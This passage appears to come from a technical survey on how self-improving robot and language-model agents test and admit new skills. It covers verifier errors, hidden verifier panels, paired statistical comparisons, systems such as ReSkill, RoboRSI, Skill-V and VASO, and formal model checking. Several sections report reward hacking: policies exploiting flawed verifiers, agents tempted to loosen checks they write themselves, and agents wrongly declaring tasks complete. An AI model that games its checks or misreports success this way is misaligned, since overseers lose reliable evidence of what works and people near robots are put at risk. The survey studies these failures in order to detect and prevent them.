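An improvement loop keeps whichever program passes the rule most often. A program that always leaves the bottle in front of the bin passes every time, and it may score higher than programs that use the bin because it never has to lift the bottle over the rim. The rule is wrong about every one of this program's rollouts, even though the rule hasn't changed. Its 99% accuracy held for ordinary failures, which the loop no longer produces.

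An agent can learn to exploit a flaw in a verifier without reading its code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that repeated reward feedback is enough, because training makes rewarded behavior more common.

The clearest measurements come from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A judge model rewarded it for each checklist item its answer satisfied. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models not used in training graded answers to 300 test questions in each subject. Among the items that the judge had newly begun to credit, the researchers counted a credit as wrong if all three graders rejected it.

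With a weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, this judge had agreed with the graders on 83% of medical items, which did not predict the rise. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The graders are also language models and may share some of the judges' errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run per set-up.

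A better judge didn't fix an incomplete checklist. In the medical run with the strong judge, graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer and less accurate, and the checklist barely covered those faults. A robot could likewise score well after breaking a bottle if its checklist only requires the bottle to be in the bin, which is why SafeManip's separate safety score is useful.

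#### Which errors do the damage?

Not every verifier error leads to reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of language models and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

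Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Researchers still disagree about how much training contributes to hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to wrong passes, and any hacking comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training itself makes hacking more common. The paper's experiments support the second account for widely shared shortcuts. Hacking rose as a shortcut applied to more questions, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. If a camera's images don't show whether an object is in front of the bin or in it, the same shortcut would be available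 on every task that uses the bin, so this flaw is more worrying than an occasional blurred image.

There is little direct evidence from robots. Wan and colleagues, whose search ended in early July 2026, found that how well learned robot verifiers resist hacking is largely unstudied. The developers of each reward model report how well their own model resists hacking, and no shared benchmark compares them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes one case, in which an agent was trained to assemble a nut using a vision-language model's verdicts as its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early.

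On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on recorded episodes and the success of the policy trained with that judge. Accuracy is therefore a sensible way to choose between judges, but it doesn't give the failure rate of a skill that has already been optimised against the chosen judge.

#### Why the margin of error expires

Some verifiers come with a margin of error, which developers often set using conformal prediction. They run the verifier on recordings they didn't use to train it and whose outcomes they know, then measure its errors. Suppose a verifier predicts how close the arm will come to a person's hand, and in 95% of the recordings it overestimates the distance by no more than 4 cm. If it later predicts 10 cm, the developers can expect the arm to stay at least 6 cm away. The 4 cm margin should hold for 95% of later predictions.

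This holds only if the later rollouts come from the same pool as the recordings. A new skill may fail this condition from the start. For example, SAFE detects failures from a VLA's internal signals and has a calibrated limit on false alarms, but Wan and colleagues point out that this limit can fail on tasks outside the calibration data. Keeping only the rollouts with high scores also changes the pool, as does training the policy against the verifier, which leads the policy to produce more of the rollouts that the verifier scores wrongly.

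Developers can recalibrate continuously, but the methods for doing so guarantee the stated accuracy only in the long run, which is little help with a skill that the robot has used only twenty times.

### A panel of verifiers that the agent never sees

Wan and colleagues propose a way to detect reward hacking without waiting for a shared benchmark. At each training checkpoint, developers use a panel of other verifiers, which the policy must never have trained against, to check the rollouts that the training verifier passed. They then report the share of these rollouts that the panel rejects.

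They can also compare the improvement under both:

confirmed share = Δpanel / Δtraining

The confirmed share is Δpanel, the rise in the panel's score from the first checkpoint to the last, divided by Δtraining, the rise in the training verifier's score over the same period. If the training verifier's success rate goes from 40% to 90% and the panel's goes from 40% to 55%, the confirmed share is 15/50, or 0.3. A value of 1 means that the panel's score rose as much as the training verifier's. A negative value means that the panel's score fell while the training verifier's rose. Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both Δpanel and Δtraining, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training gain is small.

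The panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Three vision models that watch the bin through the same camera would probably all mistake the bottle standing in front of the bin for one inside it. A scale under the bin would not register the bottle, and a person looking into the bin would see that it was empty.

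The panel also has to stay hidden from the agent. If the agent receives the panel's verdict, revises the skill and tries again, the panel becomes another training verifier. A company that adds skills every week would therefore need new test cases or a limit on how much the agent learns from each rejection.

In simulation, developers can also compare the verifier with the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a language model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every rollout, which showed the two diverging at each step. Developers could do the same in a robot simulator, with a camera-based verifier as the reward and the simulator's exact object positions as the reference.

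Another option is to search for the verifier's errors before training, by generating many failed attempts and checking whether it passes any of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this with verifiers for language models. It warns that finding no errors shows only that the verifier made none on the generated cases. Wan and colleagues want developers to report nine measurements, including such a search, and say that no one in robotics has yet run one against a learned verifier.

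All of these methods bring in evidence from outside the training verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this is necessary for language models trained against an automatic verifier. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, even if every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. A program that reads only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

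The proof assumes, in the verifier's favor, that it never rejects a correct answer. Moya and colleagues also show that the problem can be addressed with audits, in which someone determines whether particular accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers was enough to reduce accepted errors and raise correctness. For a robot, a person can do the same kind of audit by watching a sample of the rollouts that passed.

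### When the agent writes its own check

The main reason to let an agent write the success check for its own skill is that people can't write one for every skill a fleet of robots produces overnight. People can still run the agent's check on old recordings to see where it gives the wrong result.

Agent-written checks can work well when they are judged against a reference that the agent didn't write. Eureka's reward functions outperformed human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark, and the system ranked each candidate using the simulator's measure of the task, which the model hadn't written. ENPIRE's checks had a similar reference in the recordings that people had labelled.

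In Code-as-Monitor, a model writes code for the constraints that a robot must respect while it moves. The system confirms that this code runs, but according to Wan and colleagues, it doesn't test whether the code expresses what the task requires. The check can then contain the same mistake as the skill. For example, both might treat a bottle as inside the bin because the two overlap in the image.

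Gupta and Joshi report two results that support this worry. In one audit, 61.9% of the repaired software tests that language models had written were defective, because they rejected a solution known to be correct. This kind of error excludes good skills without admitting bad ones, but it would also give an agent a reason to loosen the check. In another study, a language model was trained by treating its own most common answer as correct. Within about 260 steps, the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the score it was training on kept rising.

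A modest amount of outside checking can prevent this collapse. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped it when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. So it seems reasonable to let an agent draft a check if people supply examples with known outcomes and withhold some of them from the agent.

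Recorded examples work better for testing a check of success than a check of safety. A laboratory can record a few minutes of pins going into a hole or missing it, but it can't collect a hundred recordings of the robot's arm striking someone's hand. It would have to test a safety check on staged or simulated examples.

### Skills that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the new skill for wet bottles holds them near the base, where the glass is less slippery, and passes all its tests. An older skill, which places bottles on a low shelf, passed its tests when the arm still held bottles in the middle. When the robot runs the new skill and then the older one, the gripper hits the shelf. Testing each skill separately could not have revealed this problem.

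The order in which a robot uses its skills matters, since opening a drawer and then picking up a bottle is different from trying to open the drawer with the bottle in hand. A library of 40 skills therefore has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. Revising one skill means retesting the 78 pairs that include it, 39 in which it comes first and 39 in which it comes second. At 50 trials per pair, that takes 3,900 trials, or 65 hours at one a minute. Bounding the failure rate of each of the 1,560 pairs at 0.1% would take about 4.7 million trials in total, all without a failure. There are also 59,280 ordered sequences of three different skills.

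Failures add up even if the skills don't affect each other. If each skill fails 5.8% of the time, a task that uses five of them in a row will fail about 26% of the time.

Testers don't have to run every pair, because many never occur in practice, and a description of when each skill may start and what it leaves behind can rule out others. If one skill is specified to end with the bottle upright in the gripper, and the next requires exactly that, a tester can check each skill against its own description, which takes 40 checks instead of 1,560. Text2Motion, one of the systems in Wan and colleagues' survey, does something similar before a robot moves, scoring a proposed sequence by whether the policies for those skills can carry it out.

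The descriptions used in this approach may leave out the detail that matters. "Bottle upright in the gripper" is true of both the middle grip and the low grip, but only the middle grip leaves room for the shelf. Wan and colleagues note that people maintain Text2Motion's descriptions by hand, which limits what the method covers. In a self-improving system, someone would have to update them each time the agent changed a skill.

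Skills can also interfere with each other without running in sequence, because agents read the library when they write new programs. That may be why ASPIRE's success with the soup and tomato sauce fell sharply with the 50-task library, although chance could also explain the drop. If the library caused it, testing each new entry on its own task would not have caught the problem, because the drop came on a task that the agent had never practised.

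## What tests should a new skill pass before it is kept?

The coding agent's new skill for wet bottles doesn't have to go straight into use. It can first take an admission test, which compares it with whatever the robot uses now. The test usually has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a change and saves it separately, so the current version stays as it is.
2. A tester runs the changed version from a fixed set of starting scenes, or starts.
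3. The tester runs the current version from the same starts and compares the results one by one.
4. The tester reruns older tasks that depend on the changed skill.
5. The tester accepts the change, rejects it or accepts it on trial. The old version stays in storage so that the robot can return to it, which is called rolling back.

The tester may be a person, a program or another agent. ASPIRE uses a short form of this test, in which a new agent must reproduce the success on the original task.

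Research on software agents suggests that even a simple test helps. In one system that Li surveys, CoEvoSkills, success on a benchmark fell from 71.1% to 41.1% when researchers removed the verifier. Another, SkillWeaver, learns skills for using websites. Without its practice and verification steps, it did worse on its hardest tasks than an agent with no skill library.

Li warns that these results favour some verification over none but don't show that more is always better. Running a skill is a precise but narrow check, because success in one test doesn't prove that the skill works elsewhere. Published skills need testing too. In a benchmark of 49 public skills for software engineering, 39 brought no improvement and three made the results worse.

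### Comparing two versions on the same starts

Suppose a tester runs the old and new bottle grips from the same 20 starts. The old grip succeeds 12 times and the new one 14 times. Both get the same result on 16 starts. On the other four, the new grip succeeds three times where the old one failed, and fails once where the old one succeeded.

The 16 ties give no evidence about which grip is better, so a sign test uses only the other four starts. If the grips were equally good, each of those four would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction, is

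p = 2 × (4 + 1) / 2⁴ = 0.625

Exactly three of the four starts can favour the new grip in four ways, and all four can do so in one way. Doubling that total includes the same splits in favour of the old grip. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 63% of the time (p ≈ 0.63), whereas testers commonly require p to be below 0.05. The two extra successes are therefore very weak evidence that the new grip is better.

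Testing the old and new versions of a skill from the same starting scenes makes the comparison fairer because neither version gets more of the easy ones. A simulator can repeat a starting scene exactly, but on a real table a person can only put an object back in roughly the same place.

A strict threshold can also reject good revisions. With five repaired failures and no new ones, p is 0.0625, so a revision must repair at least six failures to pass. If the current grip succeeds from 15 of the 20 starts, there are only five failures to repair, and even a perfect revision can't pass. The tester would need more starts or a looser threshold.

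### ReSkill: testing the whole task

*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a longer admission test into a system that writes and repairs robot programs. Each program is a graph of stages, such as looking over the table, grasping a tool, placing it and returning home. Each stage has conditions for starting and finishing, and ends with a status of pass, fail or unknown. A missing camera view leads to "unknown", which doesn't count as success. After a failed attempt, the agent finds the earliest stage that went wrong and revises either the skill used there or the stages and the conditions that connect them.

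The revised program, or candidate, goes through four rounds of testing:

- It runs on three development layouts, which are arrangements of objects that the agent can study. It must do no worse than the best version so far.
- It runs on the full development set of eight layouts and receives a score.
- If the score is promising, it runs on two groups of robustness layouts with other starting conditions.
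- It runs against the current version on paired test layouts.

The score for the full development set is

J = 100 × SR + S

where SR is the share of episodes in which the whole task succeeded and S is the average partial credit, from 0 to 100. A perfect program scores 200. Partial credit separates versions that complete the task equally often.

The agent that writes the program can't see the recordings from the test layouts. A second agent, the orchestrator, makes the final comparison and decides whether to adopt the candidate. Both run on Claude Opus 5.5. People occasionally gave general directions but did not edit the programs or decide which ones to keep.

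Sun and colleagues tightened the rules during the project because candidates kept improving on the development layouts but not on the test layouts. For tasks where this happened, a candidate must now beat the current version on the test layouts and do no worse on the robustness layouts. If two versions are within four successes of each other in 64 episodes, the orchestrator reruns both at least twice on the layouts where their results differ. It then compares the totals without a significance test.

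One task was to put a tape measure, a hammer, a wrench and pliers into matching slots. The agent tested eight versions on the same 40 layouts:

| Round | Main change | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Looks again if a tool's outline is cut off | 20 |
| 7 | Chooses better grasp points | 24 |
| 10 | Checks each placement and grasps the tool again if needed | 33 |
| 11 | Stops lowering the pliers on contact | 26 (rejected) |
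| 12 | Then presses the pliers down a fixed distance | 27 (rejected) |
| 13 | Measures whether a tool is tilted | 35 |
| 14 | Presses down the raised side | 37 |
| 15 | Allows a second press and keeps the tool's direction | 38 (adopted) |

Rounds 11 and 12 addressed a real difficulty with the pliers but made the whole task less successful. The agent discarded both and continued from round 10.

The rise from 20 to 38 successes is far too large to be luck. The gains from later steps are less certain. Even the rise from 33 to 38 can't reach the usual significance threshold in a sign test, because at best it reflects five repaired failures and no new ones. Other evidence supports the tilt correction, though. In one recording, pressing the raised side of a tool reduced its estimated tilt from 27.6° to 1.2°.

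The same task shows why a skill should have to pass more than its own checks before it is kept. Of 202 late episodes, 26 failed, and in 24 of those the checks at the individual stages had passed. Only the simulator's check of the whole task revealed the error.

Sun and colleagues used ten tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with a two-armed robot. Average success on the development layouts rose from 30.0% for the first programs to 86.2% for the final ones. On the robustness and test layouts, the final programs averaged 83.6%, ranging from 41.7% for organising a table to 100% for building a tower. Published results for the same tasks are 36.0% for GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot directly and 9.6% for π0.5, but those systems had different inputs and training and were tested under different rules.

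Sun and colleagues could compare 317 of the agent's revisions with the previous version on the same layouts, and only 47% of them raised success. The average gain across all 317 was 3.5 percentage points. Revisions that changed both the stages and the skills raised success by 5.6 points on average, while those that changed only numerical settings raised it by 1.2. The researchers didn't run the system without its admission test, so these figures don't show how much the test contributed.

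Once adopted, a program is frozen and runs without the coding agent or any other large language model, so the version that controls the robot is the one that passed. Sun and colleagues also used simulated copies of real scenes to develop programs for eight real tasks. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot. Eight of the 18 real failures happened during contact, for example when a brush lost the block it was sweeping. Six came from perception, and four from moving to the next stage too early or too late.

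### When a revision passes by luck

On ReSkill's four hardest tasks, the agent went through 25 to 69 versions. With that many attempts, a useless revision may pass simply because it had a lucky test. Suppose an agent makes twenty worthless revisions, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. Revisions tested on the same layouts aren't fully independent, so the exact figure would differ, but the problem remains.

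Choosing the highest-scoring version also makes its score look too good. If 20 versions each succeed half the time and the tester runs each from 20 starts, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds 14 or more times. ReSkill's 83.6% has this weakness because it includes episodes the orchestrator used to choose the programs. Sun and colleagues describe it as performance during development and say that final validation needs layouts that were not used in revision or selection.

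A tester can correct for the number of attempts by making each test stricter. With twenty revisions, limiting the chance of a lucky pass to 0.25% per revision keeps the overall chance just below 5%, but detecting real improvements then takes many more trials. The alternative is to choose the best revision first, then test it once from new starting conditions. ReSkill partly does this by switching to a second test set after the failures on the first are inspected.

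### RoboRSI: checking each step and replaying old runs

*RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's abilities into three levels. Base skills handle perception and movement; atomic skills reach one visible goal, such as placing an object in a container; and compound skills run a tested sequence. Every skill has a postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the skill ends.

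The system divides the work among four agents: a Planner that plans each step, an Engineer that carries it out, a Reviewer that diagnoses failures and a Manager that decides which revisions to release. Before the robot continues past an atomic task, the system checks the task's postcondition against observations made after the last action. A message that the gripper has released a package therefore doesn't count as proof that the package is in the basket.

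When an attempt fails, the Reviewer looks for the earliest broken postcondition:

k\* = min{ k : φₖ(τ) = 0 }

Here k numbers the steps in the order they finished, τ is the record of the attempt, and φₖ(τ) = 0 means the postcondition of step k was false. The repair starts at step k\*.

The revised skill goes into a separate copy of the library, where the Manager reviews the code. If a base skill has changed, the simulator runs that skill's own test and then the complete atomic task. To be released, a revision must succeed from at least two specified starting conditions and get the Manager's approval. The agents can't resubmit a failed revision unchanged.

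Two successes are weak evidence that a skill is reliable. A skill for tapping a bell passed with two successes in three trials, but a skill that works only half the time would pass such a test half the time. The code review can find faults that a few trials might miss. The Manager rejected an earlier version of the tapping skill before it ran because, if a movement check failed, the program could skip checking whether the arms were empty and had room to move.

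#### Choosing which old tasks to rerun

A change to a shared skill can affect every task that might call it, including tasks that didn't call it on their last run. Wen and colleagues show that these tasks limit how much the robot's overall failure rate J can change:

| J_new − J_old | ≤ Σ p(q), summed over the affected tasks q

where p(q) is the share of the robot's work that consists of task q. If the affected tasks make up 30% of the work, the overall failure rate can't rise or fall by more than 30 percentage points. This assumes that the revision changes nothing else the tasks share, such as general instructions or tool settings. A new grip used everywhere therefore needs far more retesting than a new way to open one drawer.

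ReSkill often avoids this problem by copying a skill into the program for another task. Changes to the copy can't break the older task, but the older task also doesn't benefit from repairs to the copy.

Rerunning old tasks takes much longer on a real robot. Wen and colleagues developed RoboRSI's floor-tidying skills over 104 runs and 24 hours of operation on a mobile robot with an arm. They replayed recordings from the four latest suitable runs through the revised code instead of repeating earlier tasks on the robot.

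In run 33, the robot rejected the correct bucket, partly because it relied on an image in which the bucket was cut off at the edge. Given the same recordings, the revised code chose an image of the whole bucket and accepted it. Replaying recordings works well for testing this kind of decision, but it can't show the result of a movement the robot didn't make. In another case, the robot released a bath pouf outside its bucket. Wen and colleagues checked the new placement method on recordings but ran no matching physical trial.

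#### Results and ablations

Wen and colleagues compared RoboRSI with three other agents that use the same language model, GPT-5.6-sol. OpenETA, which alternates between planning and acting, was the strongest of the three.

| Benchmark | RoboRSI | OpenETA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 56.0% (84/150) | 50.7% (76/150) |
| LIBERO-Pro | 49.5% (297/600) | 38.5% (231/600) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 42.1% (354/840) | 36.4% (306/840) |
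| RoboTwin | 24.0% (37/154) | 21.3% (32/150) |

RoboRSI could revise its skills during three of these evaluations, while the other agents' skills stayed fixed. In the fourth, LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as lighting and camera noise in LIBERO tasks, RoboRSI used a frozen skill library from LIBERO. That result is therefore better evidence that the skills carry over to changed conditions. The gaps on LIBERO and RoboTwin are small enough that they could be due to chance.

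The fresh checks probably account for part of the advantage. On LIBERO-Pro, the agent wrongly declared the task complete in 66% of OpenETA's failures, compared with 10% of RoboRSI's.

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. Wen and colleagues report three that bear on admission:

- A single agent that planned, acted and judged its own work solved 9 of 50 RoboTwin tasks at least once. Separate agents for these jobs solved 36.
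- On one failed task, a repair guided by the skill hierarchy changed 50 lines of code and succeeded from both starts. Two repairs made without the hierarchy changed 104 and 63 lines, and each succeeded from only one start.
- Compound skills raised success from 21.5% to 29.0% in 600 matched pairs of episodes.

The second result covers one task and two starts, so it is little more than an example. The third is much stronger evidence. In 86 pairs, only the version with compound skills succeeded, and in 41, only the version without them did. This split is less lopsided than three to one, but with 127 informative pairs instead of four, the probability of getting it by luck is below 0.0001.

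None of these experiments removed the release test itself.

### Testing when a skill applies

In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed the test for revisions and measured the effect. Their agents did not control robots; they worked in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Even a sound skill can fail in the wrong situation, so each skill in Skill-V has a contract that states when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. The system compares whether each attempt met the contract with whether the task succeeded. The contract may be too loose if an attempt meets it but the task fails, or too strict if an attempt breaks it but the task succeeds.

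A revised contract must do no worse than the old one on stored attempts by three measures:

- how often its verdict disagrees with the outcome
- how often it rejects a successful attempt
- its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful attempts and on failed ones.

With this test, the system kept 10 revisions and succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks. Without it, the system kept 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse, and succeeded on 75.0% of tasks. This is the most direct evidence here that testing revisions helps, although the agent's language model was also learning during these experiments, so some of the gap may come from differences between training runs.

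Adding skills without revising old ones gave 68.8%, below the 73.4% for a library that never changed. A competing system, Skill1, did slightly better than the full system on ALFWorld, with 97.5%, but had up to 5,000 skills, while the full system's library held about 200 entries. On WebShop, Skill-V did better, with 85.9% against 82.9%.

The test covers revisions but not completely new skills, which become available at once, before they have a testable contract. That gap would matter on a robot. The stored attempts also come from the old procedure, so they can show whether a contract's verdicts match past outcomes, but not whether a new way of moving will work.

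### Rolling back an accepted revision

Some faults appear only after a skill has entered the library. PSN, a system in Li's survey, accepts certain changes on trial and reverses them if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. This rule catches large failures quickly, but because it uses so few tasks, it may also reverse a good change due to bad luck.

Rolling back a skill requires a record of why each change was accepted, as well as the old file. Li points out that ordinary version control records who changed a file and when, but not which attempt or verifier justified the change. If a camera-based verifier later proves faulty, a company that didn't record which verifier justified each change can't tell which skills to retest.

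Restoring one skill can also break another. Suppose the agent has adjusted the low-shelf program to suit the new grip near the base of the bottle. If the robot returns to the middle grip but keeps the adjusted program, more of the bottle hangs below the gripper than the program is set for, and the robot may drive the bottle into the shelf. The tester has to restore both skills together or test the middle grip with the adjusted program.

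### What a safety test would add

ReSkill, RoboRSI and Skill-V mainly test whether the robot or agent completes its task. For example, ReSkill's program for storing tools could press a tape measure into its slot far too hard and still pass.

Some of RoboRSI's checks bear on safety. For example, its placement skill opens the gripper only if the arm has reached the target and still holds the object. But fixing four of the 53 problems that led to revisions on the real robot required knowledge that the system couldn't get from its own records. In one case, a person had to supply a speed limit of 2 cm per second for approaching an object. In another, the robot lost an object while waiting at its dock, and a person specified that it should stop moving and ask for confirmation if this happened again.

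A safety test would record speed, force, collisions and dropped objects throughout each run. Like SafeManip, it would score safety separately from success. If a tester added safety points to a score like ReSkill's J, a robot could make up for hitting someone's hand by packing a few more bottles.

The test would also need to include starting situations in which the robot should stop, such as when there is a hand in the bin or a crack in the bottle. An ordinary success test counts stopping as a failure, so an improvement loop would tend to remove that behaviour.

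For serious harm, the tester needs a fixed limit on how often it may happen as well as a comparison with the current version, because both versions may be equally dangerous. Twenty starts without a collision are far too few to show that the robot stays within that limit, since the collision rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

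## Can a new skill be proved safe?

Trials show what a skill did in the situations that testers chose. A proof covers every run that a model of the robot allows, including runs nobody has tried. But it can't show that the model matches the real robot, which limits what anyone can prove about a newly written skill.

### Model checking

Model checking is the usual way to produce such proofs automatically. A program called a model checker searches a simplified model of a system for any way to break a rule. The model consists of states and the possible transitions between them. In each state, certain propositions are true and the rest are false. For a wheeled robot, the propositions might be "person seen", "forward" and "stop".

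The rules use temporal logic, as SafeManip's do. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". The rule that the robot must stop one step after it sees a person becomes

G( person seen → X stop )

Suppose a coding agent writes a driving program that looks for obstacles but not for people. The model checker considers a person appearing at every possible moment and finds this run:

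| Step | Person seen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | forward |
| 1 | yes | forward |
| 2 | yes | forward |

The rule requires a stop at step 2, so this run breaks it. Such a run is called a counterexample. If the model checker searches every reachable state and finds no counterexample, every run of the model follows the rule, however long it lasts.

The search can become very large. Ten propositions allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and thirty allow more than a billion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on software agents, concludes that checking plans written by language models becomes intractable as the plans get longer and use more propositions. None of the studies it covers applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

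### How VASO corrects a skill

ReSkill and RoboRSI revise a skill after failed trials. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, use counterexamples instead. In their system, from the University of Texas at Austin and Iowa State University, one language model writes the skill and another uses it to write plans, which are short programs or lists of movements. The weights of both models stay fixed, so only the skill changes. It has three parts:

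s = (Γ, ψ, C)

- Γ is the set of global rules, such as stopping for people. A person supplies them, and they stay the same.
- ψ is a local rule that describes what this skill should do. The language model writes it.
- C is the contract, which the language model also writes. It contains a template for plans and a labelling function, the code that turns sensor readings and commands into propositions.

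VASO first checks whether the local rule is consistent with the global ones. It builds a model in which any combination of propositions can follow any other, then uses the model checker to try to prove that every run breaks at least one rule. If the proof succeeds, no plan could satisfy all the rules, and the language model has to rewrite the local rule. If the proof fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies them all. At first, 89% of the generated skills passed this check, and 97% passed after one round of feedback.

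Next, the second language model writes a plan, which VASO compiles into a transition system. Each command becomes a state, with an arrow to the state for the next command. The labelling function determines which propositions are true in each state. The model checker then tests this system against the global and local rules.

If the plan breaks a rule, VASO turns the result into a written correction, such as "violate specification: G(person observed -> X stop)". The first language model uses the correction to revise the contract, the second writes a new plan, and the check runs again. Yang and colleagues call the correction a "textual gradient" because it guides changes to the contract, as numerical gradients guide changes to a network's weights in training.

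### A wheeled robot meets a person

In one example, a Clearpath Jackal, a small ground vehicle, had to drive forward 5 metres and turn left. The language model's first local rule was

G( no obstacle seen or person seen → X forward )

A robot that followed this rule would keep driving after seeing a person. VASO reported a conflict with the global rule about stopping, and the language model changed the condition to "no obstacle seen and no person seen".

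The consistency check, as the paper defines it, should have accepted the first version. A set of rules passes if at least one run satisfies all of them, and a run in which nobody ever appears satisfies both of these. To find the conflict, the model checker would have to consider only runs in which a person appears, and exclude any in which the robot drives forward and stops at the same time. The paper's definition includes neither restriction.

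With the new rule in place, the first plan template told the robot to drive until it saw a person or an obstacle, then leave the loop and stop. This was safe, but the robot never started again. It broke another local rule:

F( no person and no obstacle seen ) → F( not stopped )

One rule requires the robot to move at some point if the way is clear at some point. A run breaks this rule if a person is standing in front of the robot at the start and later walks away, because the robot stays where it is. After ten rounds of correction, the template kept the loop running, and on each pass the robot stopped if it saw a person or an obstacle and otherwise drove forward. This plan satisfied every rule.

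That result depends on how the rules are worded. A robot that moves once, meets a person and then stops forever also satisfies the local rule above, because it did move at some point. The stronger rule G( way clear → F moving ) would exclude this behaviour. The rules also don't fix the length of "the next step". The Jackal's forward command sets a speed of 0.3 metres per second, so with one-second steps the vehicle could travel 30 cm towards the person before it receives the command to stop. None of the rules covers the 5 metres or the left turn, and Yang and colleagues measured task completion separately, in simulation.

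### What 97.2% compliance means

Yang and colleagues tested VASO with 11 rules and 400 plans. Five rules were for the Jackal and six were for a quadcopter drone, including limits on height and speed. Neither robot had an arm. Plans from the optimised skills reached 97.2% compliance. Optimisation took fewer than 100 samples and less than 20 minutes per skill.

The closest competitor, RLVF, retrains the language model using a verifier's feedback. It reached 93.5% and took about four times as long to train as VASO. LAD-VF, which uses the same kind of feedback to correct ordinary written instructions, levelled off near 85%. VASO scored 96.6% and about 95% in other comparisons in the paper, so its 97.2% is the highest of several estimates.

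The score for a plan π is the share of rules that it satisfies:

safety(π) = rules satisfied by π / rules checked

The 97.2% is an average of such scores, so 2.8% of the checks failed. If each plan had to satisfy five rules, the share of unsafe plans could be anywhere from 2.8%, if every unsafe plan broke all five, to 14%, if every unsafe plan broke only one. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, and it gives a drone that flies slightly too fast the same weight as a vehicle that drives at a person.

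Even a score of 100% would not prove the skill safe, because the language model writes a new plan each time and the proofs cover only the plans already checked. An operator could check every new plan and run only the ones that pass. Plans like the 2.8% that failed would then be refused before they could break a rule, as long as the check itself is correct.

The optimised skills carried over to new instructions. Yang and colleagues froze four of them and gave each five instructions not used in the optimisation, such as driving in an L-shaped path. The plans scored 92–100% for safety, depending on the skill, and completed 80–96% of the tasks.

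### What the proof takes for granted

Wan and colleagues note that a formal check needs suitable rules, accurate readings and correct assumptions about how the robot moves. VASO has weaknesses in all three.

The language model writes the labelling function, and nothing verifies it. Yang and colleagues show how this can produce a false proof. The drone may not fly faster than 1 metre per second, but one generated function calculated its speed from the north and east movements alone. For a command of 0.8 north, 0.6 east and 0.5 upwards, the function gave

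√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0

and the plan passed. The true speed was

√(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

The model checker had reasoned correctly from a wrong number. A hand-written labelling function caught the violation.

Yang and colleagues found such errors to be rare. Using generated labelling functions instead of hand-written ones lowered the final safety score by less than 1%. But the errors are easy to overlook. The altitude function printed in the paper adds the drone's downward speed where it should subtract it, so it calculates that a drone that climbs 10 metres is at −10 metres, which satisfies the rule to stay below 10. Yang and colleagues report that a plan with this climb failed the rule, so the code they ran probably differed from the printed version.

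Even a correct labelling function depends on the sensors. On the Jackal, "person seen" is true when the object detector reports a person. If the detector misses someone, the robot can drive into that person without breaking any of the rules.

The proofs also assume that skills run one after another, so they don't cover a mobile robot that reaches for a bottle while its base is still moving, or two arms that work on the same object.

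Another gap concerns the environment. The paper's problem statement requires

A ⊗ M ⊨ Γ ∧ ψ

where A is the transition system for the plan, M is a model of the environment and the robot's movement, ⊗ combines the two, and ⊨ means that every run satisfies the rules on the right. M could contain the fact that a person may appear at any moment, or that the vehicle needs some distance to brake. But where the paper describes the check on a plan, the formula is only

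A ⊨ Γ ∧ ψ

without M. The printed conversion procedure also links each command only to the next one, which produces a single line of states. Some of the paper's example models do branch, so the software may do more than this procedure. Still, the description doesn't establish that the check covers every way the surroundings could behave, which is what the problem statement asks for.

### Why contact is harder to model

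An arm that moves through empty space is fairly easy to model. Long, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining*, divide the possible joint positions of a humanoid robot's arm into a grid of cells. Their model of its movement is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ

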